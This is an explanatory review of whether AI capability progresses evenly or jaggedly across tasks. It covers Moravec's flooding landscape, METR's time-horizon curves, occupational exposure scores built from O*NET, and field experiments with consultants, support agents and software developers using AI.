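# Whether AI capability advances evenly or unevenly across tasks

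## What even and uneven progress mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves from year to year, but researchers disagree about how evenly it improves across tasks. Some describe a rising tide, with performance improving gradually on many tasks at once. Others describe jagged progress, with AI far ahead of people on some tasks and well behind them on others that look no harder. The answer would help predict which jobs will change and when. It also matters to people who check AI's work, who want to know what a system's success at one task suggests about the next. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly a result of people using the same words for different things.

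The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early picture of even progress in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He compared computer performance to water slowly flooding a "landscape of human competence", with arithmetic and rote memorization in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. By his account, the water had begun to drown the lowlands half a century earlier, driving out human calculators and record clerks. It had reached the foothills by the late 1990s, and at that rate it would cover the peaks within another half century.

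Moravec compares computer capability to water rising to the same level everywhere over a landscape whose height represents human ability. A computer is a universal machine, so its potential "extends uniformly" over all tasks, while human ability is strong where survival long depended on it and weak elsewhere. In this picture capability grows evenly, but at any given date the results are very uneven relative to people, with computers far ahead at arithmetic and still behind at walking. The tasks where computers are still behind therefore do not refute Moravec, and a steady rise in capability does not show that AI is about equally good at everything.

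The physicist Max Tegmark later redrew the landscape for the book *Life 3.0*. His caption, reproduced in *AI: The Great Flood*, defines elevation as the difficulty of a task for computers. On that definition the water is almost bound to be level, because whatever computers master next counts as the next lowest ground. The image makes a testable claim only if someone fixes the heights beforehand. Moravec more or less did, but chess already fit the picture poorly. He estimated that the special chips in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a computer running 3 trillion instructions per second. The machine's general-purpose power was about a three-thousandth of that. The prestige of chess had drawn money and talent, so the water stood much higher there than in neighboring areas.

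The word "jagged" is newer. *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence* (O'Toole, 2026) traces the term "jagged intelligence" to a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on 25 July 2024. He used it to describe how large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, could solve complex mathematics problems but still get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick replied that a 2023 paper he had co-written, on an experiment with management consultants, had called this the "jagged frontier", meaning the irregular boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly. Karpathy conceded that he might have come across that term.

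The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) gives a more everyday example. In the summer of 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told various chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away. He asked whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk.

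Since then, people have applied the word to largely unrelated things. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, list research on AI help that improves some work and worsens other work, on larger models that score lower on certain tests, and on accuracy that drops when a model reasons for longer. Narrower terms help to distinguish these findings.

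### Three kinds of unevenness

Suppose an AI system attempts three tasks on two dates, and a skilled person would pass each task about 95% of the time. The scores are invented.

| Task | First date | Second date |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a business letter | 85% | 95% |
| Translate a legal letter | 45% | 55% |
| Plan a delivery round | 20% | 60% |

*Level unevenness* means that AI does much better on some tasks than on others at a given moment, compared with people. Comparing the tasks within either column shows this. *Growth unevenness* means that AI improves faster on some tasks than on others over a given period. Here, delivery planning gained 40 points, while each kind of letter gained 10. *Local unevenness* means that AI succeeds on one task and fails on another that looks similar, which makes success hard to predict. Someone who had tried the system only on business letters would not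 expect it to fail on a legal one.

Even growth does not necessarily make levels even. Scores on the two kinds of letter rise by the same number of points, so the 40-point gap between them never closes. Uneven growth can make levels more even, as when delivery planning improves much faster than the other tasks and the gap between the best and worst task shrinks from 65 points to 40.

Local unevenness is the hardest of the three to see in a table, because averages hide it. A score of 45% on legal letters could mean that the system has a roughly even chance of succeeding at each letter, or that it always succeeds at some and always fails at others. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI errors as "local" and "opaque", in that a small change in phrasing or formatting can turn a right answer into a confident wrong one. People's abilities are uneven too, but The Yale Review's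 *Jagged Intelligence* points out that in people one skill often predicts similar skills, and that this inference fails with AI.

### Which tasks, which people, which scale

How much unevenness people find depends on how they divide the work into tasks. Merging the two kinds of letter into one task, "translate a letter", gives scores of 65% and 75% (if the two are equally common) and hides the local unevenness. Mathur and colleagues' own experiment shows the same thing with real data. They asked 30 versions of language models for as many distinct, coherent ideas as possible on 155 scientific questions, and compared the results with an existing test of general creativity. Across models the two scores correlated at 0.76, so at this coarse level a model good at one was usually good at the other. But the ranking of models differed between the tests, and within science Gemini 2.5 Pro did well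 on condensed matter physics and less well on nanoscience.

Stronger models also varied more from question to question. Some of this is automatic when a score has no ceiling, since doubling every count doubles the range. But doubling would also have raised the lowest counts, and even the strongest models produced few ideas on some questions. Dividing the questions into smaller groups will tend to show more unevenness, partly because smaller groups give noisier scores, and there is no natural point at which to stop dividing. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that there is "no canonical distribution of tasks".

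The same paper calls "human" an ill-defined standard, because people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compared how long different people took to fix issues in the internal code of METR, the research non-profit that ran the study. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Measured by contractors' times, a fix that takes a maintainer ten minutes might count as a fifty-minute task or a three-hour one. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Because the ratio varies this much between tasks, changing the comparison group can change which tasks AI seems to be good at, whereas a constant ratio would shift all tasks together and leave the unevenness unchanged.

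Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and treats jaggedness as relative to whose abilities are used as the standard. A scientist who was a bat would report that humans have "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar". That seems right about intelligence in the abstract, but it is less useful to someone deciding what work to give to a machine, because the alternative is a person and so the relevant comparison is with humans.

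How even progress looks also depends on the scale used to measure it. In the table, business letters and legal letters both gain ten points, the smallest gain of any task. Measured in odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), business letters improve by a factor of 3.4 and legal letters by only 1.5. Delivery planning improves most on both scales, with its odds rising by a factor of 6. But business letters improve most when measured by the share of failures eliminated, losing two-thirds of theirs compared with half for delivery planning.

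None of these scales is correct for all purposes. Lewis suggests that the last fraction of a percent may be what matters for an autopilot, while any success rate at all might be transformative for scientific breakthroughs. Changing the scale preserves the order of scores, so 95% is still better than 85%, but claims about how much faster one task improved than another depend much more on the scale used.

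### The success-duration curve

Task length offers a further scale, and a good deal of the argument about even progress runs through it. METR's researchers time skilled people on each task, let an AI system try the same task several times, and fit a curve to the results. This success-duration curve shows how AI's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. Its usual form is logistic, a stretched S that starts near 100% for very short tasks and sinks towards zero for very long ones. With base-ten logarithms it reads:

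p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₁₀ h − log₁₀ t)))

Here p(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes skilled people time t, and h and b are fitted to each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half, so h is the *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The slope b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each tenfold increase in length divides the odds of success by e^b, which is about 7.4 for b = 2 and 1.35 for b = 0.3.

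The same curve also gives horizons at other success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time was 4 to 6 times shorter than the length at which it succeeds half the time. A fivefold gap corresponds to a slope of about 2.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour time horizon does not mean the AI works for two hours; it is typically several times faster than people on tasks it completes. A task also counts as long only if its parts are connected. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

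A smooth curve can hide a lot of unevenness among tasks of similar length, because a 50% success rate seldom means that the AI has an even chance at each task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that repeated attempts by the same AI at the same task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

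The slope affects how people experience AI progress on the tasks they do for work. Two hypothetical systems, each with a one-hour horizon, illustrate this. The first has a slope of 2 and passes 88% of six-minute tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks. The second has a slope of 0.3 and passes 57% and 43%. If both horizons grow a hundredfold, the first system's success rate rises from 12% to 88% on ten-hour tasks, but by only 12 points on six-minute tasks, where it was already high. The second system gains about 14 points at both lengths.

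*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026), an MIT study based on workers' ratings of AI output, names the two patterns. A steep curve produces a *crashing wave* as it moves, while a flat curve produces a *rising tide*. In a crashing wave, AI goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding on a narrow set of tasks in a short time.

How long the first system's wave takes depends on the speed of progress as well as the slope. A hundredfold rise is between six and seven doublings, which would take almost four years at the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025. It would take a little over two and a half years at the 143-day doubling time they found using only models from 2024.

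In this example, whether a crashing wave counts as uneven growth depends entirely on the scale. Each system's log-odds rose by the same amount at every task length, so both grew evenly on that scale. The wave appears in percentages because the first system's levels were widely spread and because percentages are compressed near 0 and 100. Mertens and colleagues show that a given gain in log-odds adds the most percentage points where success is middling. Tripling the odds raises a 50% success rate to 75%, but a 90% rate to only 96%.

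The slope also distorts comparisons of speed. If both systems' odds of success triple, each passes 75% of one-hour tasks. But the steep system's horizon grows to about three and a half hours, while the flat system's grows to some 4,600 hours, more than two years of full-time work. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates.

Even on one curve, multiplying task length by the same factor need not add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that on METR's tasks, difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis makes the same point with two versions of Anthropic's model Claude, whose horizons were 293 and 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to the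 horizon, that single update would be a larger advance than all progress in AI up to the earlier version. Measured in doublings, the gain was 1.3, which sounds like only a good update.

A finding that AI progress is smooth or jagged is incomplete unless readers know which kind of unevenness the researchers measured (level, growth or local). Readers also need to know which tasks the researchers chose, how finely they divided those tasks, which people they compared AI with, and what scale they used.

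## Scores of how exposed each job is to AI

Most studies of AI and jobs take their tasks from O\*NET, a public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It covers about 1,000 occupations and some 19,000 tasks, such as a nurse setting up a ventilator or an online merchant confirming a shipment by email. O\*NET also groups tasks from different jobs into broader categories. *Navigating the research on AI's impact on work* (Chanoi, 2026) gives the example of "Thinking Creatively", which includes both a bartender creating drink recipes and a scientist developing data models.

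Researchers use the list to estimate each job's *exposure*, meaning how much of its work AI could speed up or do. They usually judge each task from its written description, without having an AI attempt it. This lets them cover nearly the whole economy, which no experiment could, but the scores don't measure AI's actual performance.

### From task labels to a job's score

The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which rates each task by whether a large language model could at least halve the time a person needs to do it, with results the recipient would find equally good. The paper labels a task E1 (direct exposure) if ChatGPT alone could do this, E2 if it would take extra software built around the model, and E0 (no exposure) otherwise.

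Eloundou and colleagues labeled many of the tasks and activities themselves and hired people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI to label others. They also had an early version of GPT-4 label every task. The human labelers knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, which the researchers list as a basic limitation. People and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed, compared with the roughly 75% expected from random labeling, since each applied the label to only about 15% of tasks. People and GPT-4 agreed much more closely on the overall exposure of whole jobs, so the scores are more reliable for jobs than for single tasks.

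Three scores each summarize a job's task labels as a single number. α (alpha) counts only direct exposure, β (beta) also counts software exposure at half weight, and ζ (zeta) counts both equally. The example below applies them to an invented property manager with ten tasks.

| Task | Label | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write advertisements for empty flats | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Draft replies to tenants' letters | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
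| Match rent payments to bank records | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Schedule repairs with contractors | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Find old lease terms in company files | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Compile monthly accounts | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Show flats to visitors | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspect flats for damage | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand over keys | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calm disputes between neighbors | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
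| **Job score** | | **20%** | **40%** | **60%** |

A β score can be lower than the share of tasks that AI could speed up. The manager's score is 40%, although AI could speed up six tasks in ten, because four of those six get half credit. The score also depends on how the tasks are weighted. In some calculations, Eloundou and colleagues gave double weight to the tasks that O\*NET lists as core to a job. If the four in-person tasks were core and the rest were not, the manager's β would fall to 29%. Even so, they found some of their results curious, such as a fairly high score for barbers, and suggested that the cause was ignoring how important each task is to the job.

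Their headline estimate in 2023, which used β, was that about 80% of US workers were in jobs with at least 10% of tasks exposed, and 19% were in jobs with at least half exposed. Using the human labels, the share of workers in jobs at least half exposed was 3% by α and 49% by ζ. These two shares differ only because α and ζ give different amounts of credit for software that mostly did not exist yet.

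Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, call this a choice "that no data can settle". They had seven openly available language models relabel the tasks with 2026 AI in mind, and the new labels differed from the 2023 labels mostly on tasks that need added software. They also adjusted their index towards records of Claude use. The index gives fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores do if those tasks get half credit, but more if they get none. The property manager would count as more than half exposed at any credit above 0.75.

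### Scores from abilities and from use

The economists Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans started from abilities instead of tasks. They asked survey respondents how closely ten applications of AI related to the abilities that O\*NET lists for each job. Chanoi reports a score of 1.272 for computer programmers and 0.034 for manicurists and pedicurists. These scores only compare jobs with one another and do not represent shares.

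This method is quite different from the newer ones and uses data from 2020, but it ranks jobs in much the same way. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between the Felten scores and a set of exposure scores for language models. Eloundou and colleagues found little connection between the Felten scores and their own, but their regression included seven other measures of automation, which could have accounted for most of what the two sets share.

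Other researchers start with records of what people use AI for. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic count a task if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and people use Claude for it often enough at work. They give fully automated use full weight and assistance half, then average across each job's tasks, weighted by the time each takes. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives, with data entry keyers at 67%. About 30% of workers score zero, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders. Computer and mathematical jobs as a group have a theoretical score of 94%, based on feasibility alone, and an observed score of 33%.

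*Working with AI*, a Microsoft study by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), sorts 200,000 conversations with the Bing Copilot chatbot from 2024 into 332 work activities. An activity counts towards a job's score if it makes up at least 0.05% of use. The study then adjusts the score for how often Copilot seemed to complete the user's task and how much of the activity it could handle. Interpreters, writers and mathematicians rank near the top, and nursing assistants and construction workers near the bottom. The scores correlate at 0.73 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, though proofreaders and software developers score higher on the Microsoft measure.

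All of these measures give high scores to writing, programming and office work and low scores to manual work. They differ more in how strongly exposure correlates with pay. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the field, finds correlations of 0.27 to 0.54 between wages and recent AI exposure scores, while Tomlinson and colleagues find only 0.13. On their measure, retail sales workers score 0.30, higher than engineers at 0.22 and lawyers and judges at 0.17.

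Some of that may come from using broad activities. Eloundou and colleagues point out that casino cashiers and online merchants share the activity of executing sales, although the cashiers do it in person and the merchants do it entirely by computer. Similarly, a chatbot that helps someone answer a customer's email could raise the score of a shop assistant who answers customers face to face. Tomlinson and colleagues correct for physical tasks when they score what the AI does, but not when they score what the user is trying to do.

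The agreement between measures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the measures are not independent. Mouchel and colleagues note that Anthropic's measure excludes any task the 2023 labels rate as unexposed, however much people use Claude for it. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published in August 2026 combine five sources, three of which use the 2023 labels or the rules behind them.

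### Potential at one date

Exposure scores are evidence of level unevenness, but only in AI's potential. By β, no workers in the jobs that need the least preparation were in occupations more than half exposed, compared with 34.5% of those in jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree. The scores do not show how often AI succeeds, so a task that AI would do well 95% of the time could get the same label as one it would do well 70% of the time. To measure success rates, people must judge actual output, as workers did in the MIT study by Mertens and colleagues and as experts do in GDPval, OpenAI's test built from paid work. Averaging over a job's tasks also hides any local unevenness among them.

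A score from one date doesn't measure growth either. BLS converts each source to percentile ranks, so if AI became able to do twice as much of every job, no job's rank would change. BLS also notes that its three theoretical sources assume AI is no more capable than it was in mid-2023.

Repeating a usage measure does not fully solve the problem, because a job's score can rise when more people try AI on its tasks, even if the AI gets no better at them. Scores on the Microsoft measure rose over the nine months of 2024 that Tomlinson and colleagues studied, mainly because people used Copilot for a wider range of activities. Completion rates rose less. Use was still patchy in more recent data. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 105,000 conversations with Microsoft's workplace chatbot from February 2026, and only 169 of the 332 activities passed the same 0.05% threshold.

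*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025; updated November 2026) is the most direct attempt to estimate growth in exposure. It splits the O\*NET tasks into 99,157 subtasks and uses language models from three companies to rate each one for four stages of AI: before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. Exposure rose most in technical occupations and little in healthcare and service work, which suggests uneven growth. But the ratings are language models' estimates of what AI could do at each stage, not results from testing AI systems on the subtasks.

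Anthropic's latest *Economic Index* report, from June 2026, points the other way. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users on what share of their work AI could do alone now and what share it could do in a year. People in more exposed jobs gave higher shares for both dates, but they expected about the same increase as everyone else. Anthropic calls this consistent with a "rising tide". However, the survey only measures expectations, and respondents answered in five broad bands. They were also regular Claude users, who may differ from people in the same jobs who don't use it.

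### Use, employment and pay

Exposure predicts use fairly well. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues labeled about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and those tasks later accounted for 68% of Claude use. Unexposed tasks made up roughly half of the list and accounted for 3% of use. Claude's users are an unusual group, but Dominski and colleagues also found that the rise in a job's exposure closely tracked the AI adoption workers reported in a separate US survey.

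Technology that can do a task may still go largely unused. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks.

The link to employment is much less clear. Massenkoff and McCrory found that for every 10-point increase in a job's observed exposure, the BLS forecast of its growth to 2034 was 0.6 percentage points lower. The 2023 scores alone showed no such relationship. They present the link with observed exposure as some validation from independent forecasts. But according to BLS slides on its projections, BLS used the Felten and Eloundou scores to choose which occupations to examine for effects of AI, so the forecasts may partly reflect the scores.

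Employment data are a better test. Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, and they could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. Hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into exposed jobs was 14% lower than in 2022, but the drop was barely statistically significant.

Dominski and colleagues, using data to June 2026, found that total employment did not fall in the occupations whose exposure rose most. But the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for every 12-point rise in exposure. Unemployment among young people who had worked in these jobs did not rise, so employers were probably hiring fewer young people rather than laying more off. The same comparison for 2017 to 2022 showed no such pattern.

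This is the best evidence so far that exposure predicts changes in employment, though Dominski and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline. Other researchers attribute the decline to remote work or say it began before ChatGPT, and studies of Nordic records find little effect on young workers. When Dominski and colleagues accounted for each job's level of remote work, the estimated decline shrank by up to half. The decline was also concentrated in office and customer service jobs, among young people without degrees. The technical jobs where exposure rose most contributed little, so a larger rise in exposure did not reliably mean a larger loss of young workers.

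In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) report that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in jobs with high Claude use, with no effect on employment. They found the largest decline, 24.3%, among service workers, and no significant effect among top earners. This is strange if AI is the cause, because Massenkoff and McCrory found that the most exposed workers earned 47% more than workers with no observed exposure. Few service jobs involve much Claude use, so the service figure probably depends on a handful of occupations.

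Defenders of the scores reply that exposure was never a forecast of job losses. Eloundou and colleagues defined it without distinguishing between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. The public often reads it as a forecast anyway. When Karpathy published a ranking of jobs by exposure, it went viral as a guide to which jobs would disappear, and he had to explain that the ranking was a quick measure of how digital each job is.

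*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by Alex Imas and a co-author, uses a model by economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb to explain why the same score could lead to opposite outcomes. In the model, a job's output is the product of the quality of all its tasks, and each task's quality is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. Suppose AI takes over the property manager's two directly exposed tasks. The manager can then spend 25% more time on each of the other eight, which multiplies output by 1.25⁸, or about 6. Output would rise even if AI did its two tasks only half as well as the manager had. Extra time rarely improves real work that much, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

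Higher output leads to more jobs only if lower prices bring in enough new customers; otherwise, employers need fewer workers. The number of different tasks in a job also matters. Imas and a co-author worry more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task that AI may soon be able to do, than about management consultants, who are highly exposed but have many different tasks.

A high exposure score is compatible with more jobs, fewer jobs or no change, so it is not necessarily a sign of risk. This also makes the scores hard to test, because neither employment nor pay figures can show that they are wrong. Only data on how much workers in each job use AI could do that, and so far those data have mostly supported the scores.

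## Field experiments with workers who use AI

Field experiments test AI on actual work, whereas exposure scores are based on descriptions of tasks. Researchers randomly choose which workers may use AI, then compare the two groups' results, so a difference too large to be explained by chance is probably due to the AI. Each experiment covers only a few kinds of task. It also measures people working with AI, who can correct its mistakes or be misled by them, rather than AI working alone.

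### Consultants with and without GPT-4

The experiment behind the phrase "jagged frontier" took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, worked with BCG to give 758 of its consultants realistic assignments, some of them with GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Mollick is one of the nine authors. The first version appeared in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published the final one in March 2026, when GPT-4 was about three years old.

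Every consultant first did an assignment without AI, which gave the researchers a measure of their skill. For the main assignment, about a third of the consultants worked without AI, and another third had GPT-4. The rest had GPT-4 plus training videos and documents on how to prompt it. Performance counted towards the consultants' bonuses.

About half the consultants (385) had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. Their 18 tasks included proposing at least ten ideas, dividing the footwear market into segments, and writing a press release. Business students graded the answers from 1 to 10.

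The other 373 consultants got a business case adapted from the ones BCG uses in job interviews. They had to use notes from staff interviews and a spreadsheet of a company's figures to tell its chief executive which brand had the most potential for growth. Unlike the shoe tasks, the case had a right answer. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion when given the instructions and both files.

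| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last shoe task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Quality of shoe tasks (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Business case answered correctly | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Minutes spent on the business case | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Persuasiveness of the business case (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

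On the shoe tasks, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their answers 30% to 34% higher. Every group of graders preferred the work done with AI, but the size of the gain varied with who graded. When GPT-4 graded the answers, the gain was 17% to 19%. Design students who judged only the creativity of the shoe ideas found a gain of 12% to 14%, but some of the same students found a gain of 36% to 39% when they graded all 18 tasks.

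On the business case, AI made consultants less accurate. The two groups with AI were right 19 percentage points less often, on average, than the group without it. (The paper's abstract words this as "19% less likely", but in relative terms the drop is about 23%.)

A separate set of graders, who did not know the right answer, scored each recommendation for coherence and persuasiveness. AI raised these scores whether the recommendation was right or wrong. By the paper's estimates, a wrong recommendation written with AI scored about 7 out of 10, while a correct one written without AI scored about 6.

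### What one chosen task can prove

The business case is good evidence that local unevenness exists. The consultants were doing familiar work and were free to ignore the AI, and they still did worse with access to it. But the case can't show how common such tasks are, because the researchers set out to find one that consultants would do well and GPT-4 would do badly. They tested and revised their materials several times until they had it. The published result would look the same whether one consulting task in three were like this or one in a thousand. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single task of this kind is a limitation.

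The 18 shoe tasks are no more representative, since the researchers chose them after checking that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts. The experiment therefore does not show that GPT-4 helps with 18 out of every 19 consulting tasks.

It is also hard to say how similar the two assignments looked to the consultants. The researchers designed them to be about equally complex, but no consultant did both. Inventing shoes and reconciling a spreadsheet with interview notes are different kinds of work, and a consultant who had tried GPT-4 on both might have learned to trust it less on the second.

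Graders also scored the two assignments differently. They rated the shoe tasks for quality and could not mark a market segmentation as simply wrong, but the business case had a correct answer. If they had scored the business case only on persuasiveness, AI would have appeared to help there too. So this difference in scoring may explain some of the contrast between the two results.

Prompt training did little to help consultants recognize which tasks GPT-4 could do well. It slightly improved the quality of their work on the shoe tasks, but trained consultants got the business case right only 60% of the time, compared with 70.6% for untrained ones. That difference is only weakly significant, so it could be due to chance. The trained consultants also spent less time on the case, which is consistent with trusting the AI more. Most consultants with AI still got the case right, which means many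 of them either corrected GPT-4 or did not rely on it.

### Which workers gain most

AI helped nearly all kinds of consultants on the shoe tasks, but those who scored in the bottom half on the warm-up assignment improved more than those in the top half. Some of this narrowing might have happened without AI, because the comparison includes only consultants who had it, and people who do badly on one assignment partly through bad luck tend to do better on the next. Even the bottom half were highly selected, since the firm accepts about 1% of applicants.

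A much larger study of customer support found a similar pattern. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting for it. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but it comes from months of ordinary work instead of a few hours of set tasks.

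Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour. Less skilled agents gained most, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe the effect on more skilled agents as negligible. Gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom met but which were common enough for the assistant to have learned from examples.

Much of this makes sense if an assistant offers everyone roughly the same suggestion. The suggestion is then most useful to people who would have done worse without it, and useless or distracting to those who would have done better. On this account, whether a task lies inside the frontier depends on the worker as well as the AI. For example, a suggested reply might help a new support agent but waste the time of a colleague with five years' experience.

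Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite two other experiments with opposite results. In one, on law school exams, the weakest students benefited enormously from AI and the strongest did worse with it. In the other, on small businesses in Kenya, successful entrepreneurs benefited from AI advice, and struggling ones tended to do worse after following it. Perhaps business advice is only useful to people who can tell which parts of it suit their business. Support agents need less of this judgment to use a suggested reply.

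### Developers working on their own code

The consultants' tasks were chosen to suit the experiment. METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, avoided this problem by having software developers bring their own work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude models.

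Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval is 2% to 39% longer, so a slowdown is likely but its size is uncertain. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The workers in this trial differ too much from the consultants, who sped up by 25%, for the two results to show that AI in 2025 was good at consulting and bad at programming. Yadav, summarizing the trial on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people with years of experience on a project work on it very efficiently, which sets a high standard for AI to compete with. Outside contractors were much slower than maintainers on METR's own code, so the same AI tools could plausibly speed up a contractor while slowing down a maintainer.

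Results also varied among developers. About a quarter were faster with AI and three-quarters were slower, according to a blog post about the trial by the programmer Simon Willison. The only developer with more than 50 hours of experience using Cursor was among the faster ones, which might mean the others had yet to learn the tool. But each developer did only about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, so a couple of unusually hard tasks could make any developer appear slow.

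This type of experiment is even less informative about individual tasks. A developer fixes a given bug once, either with AI or without it, so nobody can observe how much AI changed the time for that bug. The researchers can compare only averages over many bugs. An overall slowdown of 19% could mean that AI slowed every task a little, or that it saved hours on some tasks and wasted even more on others.

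The result may not apply far beyond these 16 people either. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a statistical reanalysis, estimates that repeat trials could find that tasks take anywhere from 55% less time with AI to 193% more, even with no further progress in AI. This assumes that the effects of AI vary between studies as much as effects usually do in medicine and economics.

### When workers refuse to give up AI

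METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including AI agents that can carry out a whole coding task. By then it was hard to find developers willing to work without AI. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

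Both intervals include zero effect, and METR also considers the data unreliable because of which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours without it.

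The tasks developers held back are probably the ones AI helps with most, so the true speed-up is likely larger than the measured one. Their absence also makes AI's effect look more even than it is, because developers who submit only tasks they don't mind doing by hand leave out one end of the range. Their choices are some evidence of unevenness, since someone who expected AI to help equally with everything would have no reason to hold back particular tasks. But they may be wrong about which tasks AI helps with most, given how badly the developers in the first trial judged their own speed.

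METR still thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. Going from 19% slower to 18% faster in less than a year would be a large change, but METR calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the change.

Developers also did different work once they had agents, choosing tasks that suited AI. In a May 2026 note on this problem, METR separates how much AI helps on the tasks people did before, on the tasks they do now, and in the value of what they produce. These measures can differ widely. In an invented example, an analyst spends two hours a day making charts and six interviewing customers, and AI makes charts ten times faster but doesn't speed up interviews. The old day's work now takes 6.2 hours instead of 8, a speed-up of about 1.3.

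Now suppose AI makes charts so quick to make that the analyst spends four hours a day on them and four on interviews. Without AI, those charts would take 40 hours and the whole day's work 44, so the speed-up on the analyst's current mix of tasks is 5.5. The gain in value is presumably between this figure and the speed-up on the earlier mix, because nobody thought the extra charts were worth making by hand. If AI had sped up charts and interviews equally, the two speed-ups would be the same however the analyst divided the day. A single figure for AI's effect on productivity therefore means less when its abilities are more uneven.

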